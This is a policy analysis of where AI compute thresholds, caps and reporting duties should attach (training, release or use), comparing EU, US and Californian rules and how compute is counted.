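# Where AI Compute Caps and Reporting Duties Should Attach: Training, Release or Use

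## The stages of a model's life and the parts of a rule

Governments that want to limit or monitor the most powerful AI models often start with a measurable quantity, the computation that goes into them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A law can set an amount of FLOP above which developers must report to a regulator, or a cap that no developer may exceed. Lawmakers must also decide whether the rule applies when a company trains a model, when it releases the model to outsiders, or when somebody runs it. The choice matters because developers can move computation, and sometimes whole activities, from one stage to another.

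If the law limits only the size of training runs, a developer can train a smaller model and run it longer on each question, so that the model writes out pages of reasoning before it answers. A limit on training FLOP does not cover that extra computation. If the law instead requires only a safety report before release, the developer can keep the model for itself, use it to write code and run experiments for its own staff, and never have to file a report. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues more broadly that many ideas in AI governance need adjustment or an overhaul if developers put their extra computation into running models instead of pretraining them.

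### From pretraining to customers

A model's life begins with pretraining. The developer feeds trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a network and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, until it predicts text well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such run in unusual detail. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in a little under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia chips for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours. A developer that rents its chips can hardly hide a run like that from the supplier. Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a cloud company can verify how much computation a customer used without learning the customer's methods, and that the developer can estimate the total before the run starts.

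The run that produces a named model is only the last part of the work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose share listings disclosed their spending, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data (text that a model generates for use in training) and unreleased models. The final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

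Post-training turns the raw text predictor into something people can use. The developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever worked. For DeepSeek-V3, this took 5,000 chip-hours, under 0.2% of the total. A small share was normal at the time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual ratio of pretraining to post-training compute at about 100 to 1 until around September 2024. That is no longer a safe assumption. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more compute to post-train its new model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

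Developers test a model after training or, more often, during it. Their staff, and any outsiders they invite, run the model on sets of questions and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Testing usually takes very little computation compared with training. What outsiders learn depends on what the developer chooses to share.

Internal use can begin while a model is still being tested. Engineers have the model write code, and researchers have it design and run experiments for its successor. This can use a great deal of compute, and outsiders have almost no way to measure how much. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is about the best evidence available, but it is limited. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers. The outlet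 estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use combined. Anthropic runs its chips as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them. It also rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several others, so no single supplier could add up the total.

Release is an event that uses almost no compute. It is the easiest stage for a regulator to observe, because a company that wants customers has to announce its model. A developer can release a model by offering access to it on servers the developer controls, or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download. Downloaded copies run on other people's machines, where the developer can no longer count their use.

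Running the model for customers takes the least computation per act of any stage, but potentially the most in total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, notes that a single request takes far less computation than a training run, yet the total for a widely used system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It also notes that training happens over a limited period inside a closed system, usually a supercomputer, whereas each request can go to its own copy of the model on separate hardware. The developer and its hosting companies can see the totals, but a customer sees only its own requests.

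These stages don't follow a strict order. Companies continue post-training models that are already on sale, and they use finished models to write training data for unfinished ones.

### Two formulas and one example

Two rules of thumb turn the stages into numbers. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so running a model with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs the same forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. The training cost is therefore 2N + 4N, or 6N, per token:

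Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed in use

Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. For these models, the relevant count is the number of active parameters, which is how *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines N.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Running the model takes two FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so running it has used as much compute as training once it has generated 30 trillion tokens. The parameter count cancels out, so for any model the two totals are equal when it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

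Thirty trillion tokens is 30 billion answers of a thousand tokens each, which a popular service can produce in under a year. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, well before output reached today's volumes. At that rate, the example model would reach parity in 300 days.

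Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $10 million. That estimate assumes Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their peak speed, and adds 50% for failed runs and bugs. On the same assumptions, the example model would cost about $6 million to train, which makes it small by frontier standards. Epoch AI put the training cost of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million.

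The formulas are approximations, and three of their weaknesses matter for a regulator:

- The multiplier of 6 is a convention. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that empirical values typically fall between 5 and 8, which would put the example anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The formulas leave out the cost of relating each token to the earlier text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) put that at typically under 10% for the models of its day. But the cost grows with the length of the text. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used, the omitted term equals the one they kept once the text is twelve times as long, in tokens, as the network is wide. For a width of 10,000 that means 120,000 tokens, the length of a long book.
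- Equal FLOP do not mean equal chip time. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve a lower share of their peak speed in inference than in training, so those 30 trillion tokens would probably occupy the hardware for longer than the training run did.

Reinforcement learning involves both formulas. *sGPO* (2026) breaks down the compute per token for one common method: 2N to generate an attempt, 2N for a frozen reference copy of the model to score it, and 6N to update the model. Of the 10N total, 4N is spent running a model. That part of training may look much like customer traffic to a cloud company monitoring its chips.

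Developers already shift computation between stages for commercial reasons. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds the two formulas to find the least computation needed to reach a given quality over a model's whole life. In one of its cases, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. The developer could get the same quality with 17% less total computation by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. The smaller model takes more computation to train but less to run. A limit on training would push developers to do the reverse, and the amount of extra computation they would need in use to make up for less training varies with the technique and the task.

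### Coverage, due date and punished act

People who argue about whether a rule should attach to training or to release are often arguing about different parts of the rule. Any such rule has to specify which models or firms it covers, when a duty falls due, and which act the law punishes. These parts can attach to different stages of a model's life.

For example, a hypothetical law covers every model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The developer must file a safety report thirty days before release, and the law fines the developer for every day that customers run the model with no report on file. Coverage depends on training, the due date on release, and the offence on use.

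If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model keeps it for its own engineers, the law still covers the model, because its training compute is six times the threshold. But no due date is set, because the model is never released, and there are no days for which the developer can be fined, because it has no customers. Now suppose a second developer trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the threshold, and then sells 100 trillion tokens of output. The law never covers this model, even though generating that output takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the larger model's entire training run.

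Lawmakers who noticed the in-house model might move the due date to thirty days after training ends. The developer would then owe a report but would still face no fine for failing to file, because the fine depends on customers running the model. To penalize that failure, lawmakers would also have to move the punished act. Someone who asked only whether the law "applies at training" would miss this.

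The three parts do constrain one another in one respect, because the fact that decides coverage has to be knowable by the time the duty falls due. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so a law can use it to require notice before a run begins. Heim and Koessler see value in combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, but they rule out the number of users as a first filter, at least before deployment, because it isn't known yet.

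The terminology adds to the confusion. Lawyers call the fact that makes a rule apply its "trigger", but people use the word both for whatever brings a model under the rule and for the event that starts a deadline running. "Deploy" is even less clear, because statutes differ on whether it includes a company's own use of a model.

### Caps, thresholds and reporting duties

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. A developer may lawfully cross it but then takes on the duties that come with it. A compute cap is an amount that a developer may not exceed, or may exceed only with permission. A reporting duty is an obligation to tell a regulator or the public something, and it doesn't have to depend on a compute figure. For example, a law could require any company to report a serious accident involving its model, whatever the model's size.

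One proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours strict limits on AI development, contains all of these. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes the proposal, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require declaration, approval and oversight for runs above 10^22. The proposal calls both lines "thresholds", but the upper one is a cap, and the lower one is a conditional cap because runs above it need approval. Only the declaration is a reporting duty. Under this scheme, the 100-billion-parameter model would be illegal, while the 40-billion-parameter one could go ahead if the authorities agreed.

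Compute needs to be a more reliable measure of risk to justify a cap than to justify a threshold. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an "initial filter" and say that compute, a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause, should generally not determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same view. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the result is some paperwork and an evaluation that finds nothing, whereas a cap would prevent the model from being built. However, a threshold achieves little unless a competent regulator reads the reports and has the power to act on them, while a cap doesn't require anyone to judge the model.

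Measurement error also matters more under a cap than under a reporting threshold. With a multiplier anywhere between 5 and 8, two honest engineers could estimate the example model's compute at 5 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the reporting threshold is 6 × 10^24, a cautious developer can simply file the report. But a cap at that level would make the same training run lawful by one estimate and a breach by the other.

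## Rules that attach to training

Laws use training compute thresholds in two ways. Usually, a threshold only determines which developers or models the law covers, and the duties fall due at another time, often at release. More rarely, crossing the threshold or planning to cross it starts a deadline, and the developer must fulfill a duty to the regulator before the training run has finished or even begun.

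### Who is covered

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main example of the first job. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classes such a model as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so these duties would not apply. With twice as much data, training would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the duties would apply.

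Even the smaller version would still be subject to some of the Act's rules. Providers of all general-purpose models have a lighter set of duties, mostly on documentation and copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rough test, if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

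The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and crossing the 10^25 line is only evidence that they do. A provider above the line may argue that its model's capabilities fall short, but it must supply proof, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, and it owes all the duties while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept a claim that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view the risk remains and the provider must keep mitigating it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users.

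American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The Biden administration adopted it in Executive Order 14110 in 2023 and again in an export-control rule in January 2025, and California's SB 53 of 2025 also uses it. As Heim and Koessler pointed out, the two thresholds amounted to different policies in mid-2024. The EU threshold covered a handful of the strongest models then available, probably including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold. The US government would therefore be told about the next generation of models, while the EU would also check the current one.

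### Duties before or during the run

The EU also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips well ahead of a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before they start. If a developer concludes on 1 March that a run beginning on 1 May will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the notice is due by 15 March, more than six weeks before training begins.

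A developer whose estimate falls short has to keep counting. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run, and it regards everything the same provider later does to the model, even after putting it on sale, as work on the same model. A developer that pretrains with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later can't call the result a new, small model. It has crossed the line and owes a notice. (Which computation goes into the total is a dispute of its own.)

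The European Commission asks that the notice give only the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an account of how the provider reached the estimate. A regulator learns that a model is coming and roughly how large it is, but nothing yet about what it can do. The duty also falls on "providers", which the Act defines as those who place a model on the market, so it is much less certain whether it applies to a developer that never intends to sell. The guidelines bind the Commission's own enforcement more than they bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

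Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order didn't require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler thought the reporting duty would lead companies to do it anyway, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

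The order set a second threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as genomes. Hooker (2024) noted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded this threshold sixfold without presenting a clearly different risk from its predecessors. A developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set, so that the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher, would apply instead.

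In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies file these reports every quarter, covering any training run above 10^26 FLOP that was under way or planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. One advantage of a fixed schedule over the EU's method is that nobody has to establish when a company "knew" its model would cross the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule.

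California's SB 1047 would have gone further than either by requiring safety measures before training as well as reporting. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before starting such a run, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

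In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The first objection is only partly fair. A duty that falls due before training can't depend on where people will later use the model, and stolen weights are dangerous whatever the intended use. But Newsom was right that a training rule doesn't address harms such as discrimination by a hiring tool. Heim and Koessler agree that such harms need rules on the application, whatever the model's compute, and the AI Act has a separate chapter for them.

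### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler first argue that training compute is a practical basis for rules because developers can estimate it before a run and outsiders can check it. Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, but developers can't run them until there is a model to test.

They also argue that training compute is hard to game. With a given architecture and training method, a developer that cuts compute gets a weaker model, which is generally less dangerous. Under a rule based on a benchmark score, a developer might hold the score down without giving up much ability. Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. They estimate that a final training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups.

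Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to Newsom and the academic critics, argues that if regulators dropped compute thresholds and judged every model by its measured capabilities, somebody would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that foreseeably pose no danger. Start-ups, unlike the largest companies, couldn't afford those tests. The argument is persuasive as long as the tests stay expensive and the thresholds miss few dangerous models.

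The main weakness of training compute as a measure is its indirect link to risk. Training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting text), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk, which also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Each step weakens the connection. If all three correlations were 0.8 and compute and risk were connected in no other way, they would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. Their general principle is that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. They compare this approach to American environmental assessments, which study the actual hazard at a site only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

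### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks that compute thresholds as governments have written them are likely to fail even as filters. One of her complaints is that no government has justified its number. Nobody has shown that a model's risk changes in any particular way at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Her critics don't really dispute this. Heim and Koessler say they are highly uncertain about where the line should go, and they defend the two figures based on where they fall relative to the strongest existing models rather than on a level of danger.

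Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

That comparison does less damage to the case for compute thresholds than it seems to, because it measures parameters rather than compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6N rule, the small Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24, so Falcon used about five times as much compute, though it has roughly twenty times as many parameters. Both models also fall below 10^25 FLOP. The example shows that compute ranks mid-range models poorly, but not that small training runs beat the largest ones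 of the same period. Transformer replies that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict what a given amount of compute will produce. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, reliably predict only pretraining loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Coding ability has followed a fairly smooth curve, but many other abilities haven't. Transformer draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, arguing that if nobody can tell which dangerous abilities will appear in the next generation, regulators should have the largest new models tested first. That argument seems right for using compute as a filter to select models for testing, but it wouldn't justify a cap on compute.

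Another objection is that a FLOP count doesn't show whether a model has had safety training or is connected to search tools and other models. A two-stage system accounts for safety training, since testing comes after the compute filter. It handles these connections less well, because several modest models working together could be more dangerous than any of them alone, and none would reach the testing stage.

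Her objection about work done after pretraining has grown stronger since 2024. She cites an estimate that techniques applied after pretraining or during use can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler accept the same range. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about an order of magnitude lower as a buffer, and expected that such techniques would not let a model skip whole generations of scaling. Their position was reasonable while post-training used a small share of the compute, but it is harder to defend after cases like Cursor's. Extra computation during use also widens the gap between training compute and capability. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of inference-time governance, lists the existing training-compute regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

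Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10%. Governments already use moving thresholds elsewhere. The EU, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if they have less than 60% of the median income, so the line rises with wages. But a developer planning a training run can't know where its model will rank among releases that haven't happened yet. Regulators could therefore use the index to choose which models to audit after release, but not to determine who must give notice before training.

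Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one group that rejects them as poor proxies and another that would combine them with measures closer to the risk. The paper also notes that training compute can be measured reliably but may track risk badly, while usage after release may track it well but be hard to measure. Heim and Koessler probably belong in the second group, which would put them closer to Hooker than the titles of their papers suggest.

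### How many models will cross the line

A compute threshold is a useful filter only if the regulator can examine the models that exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various training-compute thresholds by the end of 2028.

The forecast assumes that the world's total AI computation will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of a detailed industry projection (3.4-fold, given three times the weight) and the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold). The forecast assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. It assumes that the largest model each year will take between 5% and 50% of the training compute. The rest is spread across smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the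 largest typically took about 90%. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP (running total) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP (running total) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP (running total) | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
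| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far (new that year) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of new models that cross the fixed thresholds grows every year. In the median case, 32 models cross 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. A threshold tied to the largest model so far covers about 15 new models a year. That steady number suits an office with a fixed staff, and developers can plan around the threshold, unlike Hooker's index, provided that the size of the largest run is public. But models also drop out of scrutiny just because someone has built a bigger one. Kumar and Manning leave the choice open, since it depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its compute relative to the frontier.

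The method's 90% range contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, though some were near the edge. That is encouraging, but it is a weak test because the model had been fitted to data from the same years. The data came from an Epoch AI database of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones, so the medians are probably low. The totals also differ from a count under EU law, because they include Chinese models not offered in Europe and leave out modified versions that might count separately.

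The limited later figures fit the forecast fairly well. Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, after six additions in two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by December, above the median but well inside the range. Only two models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in April. Grok 4, released that July, was very likely a third, since its estimated training cost of $500 million implies about 5 × 10^26 FLOP at Clark's price of $10 million per 10^25. A total of three is the bottom of the forecast range for 2025. The evidence for 2026 is weaker because it is an expectation rather than a count. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the median of 32 for the year.

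### Efficiency gains and a fixed line

The forecast counts FLOP, and a FLOP buys more ability every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. If a given ability takes C FLOP today, then after t months it takes

C × 2^(−t/9)

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of ten every 30 months. The EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 at the end of 2026, after four halvings. The example model, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would then match a 2023 model trained on nearly 10^26. It would be about as capable as the models that Executive Order 14110 was written to cover, yet the EU would still presume that it poses no systemic risk. The nine-month figure is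 a very uncertain average, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If halving took twelve months, the efficiency gain over three years would be eightfold instead of sixteenfold.

Meanwhile, more developers can afford to cross a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, and training budgets have grown much faster. Compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year up to 2024, or tenfold every 20 months. A threshold set at the frontier soon covers many second-rank models, while excluding a growing number that would once have counted as frontier models.

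Moving the threshold fixes one of these errors and makes the other worse. If the EU raised it to 10^26, the rule would no longer cover the smaller developers or some efficient, capable models. If the EU lowered it to 10^24, the rule would cover those models but also many harmless ones. The right direction depends on the danger. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous even if the ability isn't new, so the threshold for a rule against that should fall as smaller training runs become able to produce it, at least until defences improve. A rule meant to give early warning of new abilities needs a separate threshold that rises with the compute used to train frontier models.

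Heim and Koessler expected general progress to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust, and they distinguished such progress from deliberate evasion. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger one's outputs, blurs that distinction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers who distil or reuse existing models can reach comparable abilities with far less compute, which may keep their own models below the compute threshold. They can do this as soon as they have access to the stronger model, without waiting for better algorithms.

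The AI Act has a partial remedy for each error. The Commission can designate a capable model below the compute threshold, and the provider of an unremarkable model above it can ask for an exemption. However, both remedies require staff to review models one at a time.

### The EU in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A package of amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but did not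 suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though the responsible commissioner reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data, a duty that doesn't depend on the 10^25 threshold.

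Staffing constrains enforcement of the EU AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Even if half of them fall under the Act, the unit would have about one person per model, for work that is supposed to continue throughout each model's life.

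The Commission could reduce the load by raising the threshold, which wouldn't require new legislation. Article 51 lets it change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, and the text on ai-act-law.eu says that it "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, Bertuzzi found, the Commission still had not committed to a change, and in September *Beyond Training* still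 gave the EU's threshold as 10^25 FLOP.

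## What counts towards a training total

To compare a model with a threshold, a developer first has to decide which computation counts towards the model's total. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, then trains it with reinforcement learning on another 5 trillion tokens. At the 10N per token given earlier, this adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. But if the developer counts only the 6N used to update the model, and not the 4N used to generate and score attempts, the total is 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

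In 2024, Heim and Koessler saw good reasons to count only pretraining compute. Scaling laws related performance to pretraining compute, fine-tuning added very little compute, and outside companies often did the fine-tuning, many times on the same base model. They knew of one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining. Cases like Cursor's have since made it harder to justify excluding later training.

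### What each rule includes

The EU's counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower 10^23 threshold, they count only compute that directly updates the parameters.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to a preceding model.

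| Computation | EU annex (10^25) | FRONTIER Act (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates count; generated attempts probably do | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not mentioned |
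| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer reuses | Counts | Counts, though the wording is unclear if another company trained it |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Testing and red-teaming | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The annex has no separate entry for reinforcement learning. The compute used to generate the model's attempts probably counts, because unpublished text that a model generates for training is private synthetic data. The Commission exempts the compute used to train reward models, which score the attempts, but the annex doesn't mention the compute used to run these models.

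In the Commission's example for synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. If the experiment fails and the developer throws the results away, it counts nothing. The distinction makes sense because staff may learn from a failed experiment, but the computation doesn't improve the model. Applying it depends on the developer's own records of which experiments contributed to the model.

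The exemption for experiments leaves out a lot of computation, because Denain and Wu attributed only a small share of research spending to final training runs. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would have developers count everything they spend upstream of the final system, because a developer with a reason to report a low total will find ways to exploit a narrow definition. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count doesn't discourage it. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

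The broader count is harder to game but harder to apply. If a technique is used in ten models, someone has to decide how much of the research behind it to count towards each, and Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable. Existing thresholds would also need to change. Governments chose 10^25 and 10^26 by looking at the size of training runs, so adding years of experiments to the total would push many more models over the thresholds without any of them being more capable. The itemised report, which would go further than the EU's notice, seems worth having under either definition.

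A less obvious weakness is that the annex exempts public synthetic data even when the developer generated and published it itself. The Commission's reason for the exemption, that such data may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet, doesn't apply to that developer. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, open resources, but they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began.

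Providers may use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within the margin. The error from the 6N rule alone could exceed that margin, because if the true multiplier were 8, the total would be a third above the estimate.

### A base model from another company

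The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't say who must have trained the "preceding foundation model". Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The sum is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used 10^26 on its own.

The bill's text suggests that both parts count. It includes "the original training run" without specifying whose, and it defines the model by its total computation, regardless of who paid for it. Congress could easily have limited the rule to a developer's own earlier models, but the bill contains no such limit.

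It is less clear that anyone would owe duties for the combined model. The House of Representatives bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model using the specified computing power. The first company could argue that it never trained a model above the threshold, and the second that it used only 3 × 10^25 operations. Many companies that modify models would escape most of the duties anyway, because those duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

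The phrase "substantial modification" is also a problem, because the bill elsewhere defines it as a significant change in how a *frontier* model is deployed, such as a new feature that calls for a fresh risk assessment. Taken literally, that definition excludes changes to models below 10^26, which aren't yet frontier models. The bill lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by name, so they probably count anyway, but other ways of building on a smaller model might not. The bill would require a Commerce Department official to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could settle the question.

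### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU annex, if a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce them counts towards the new model's total. But the duties fall on the "provider", and a company that modifies another company's model doesn't automatically become one.

Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

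If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed number:

- If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

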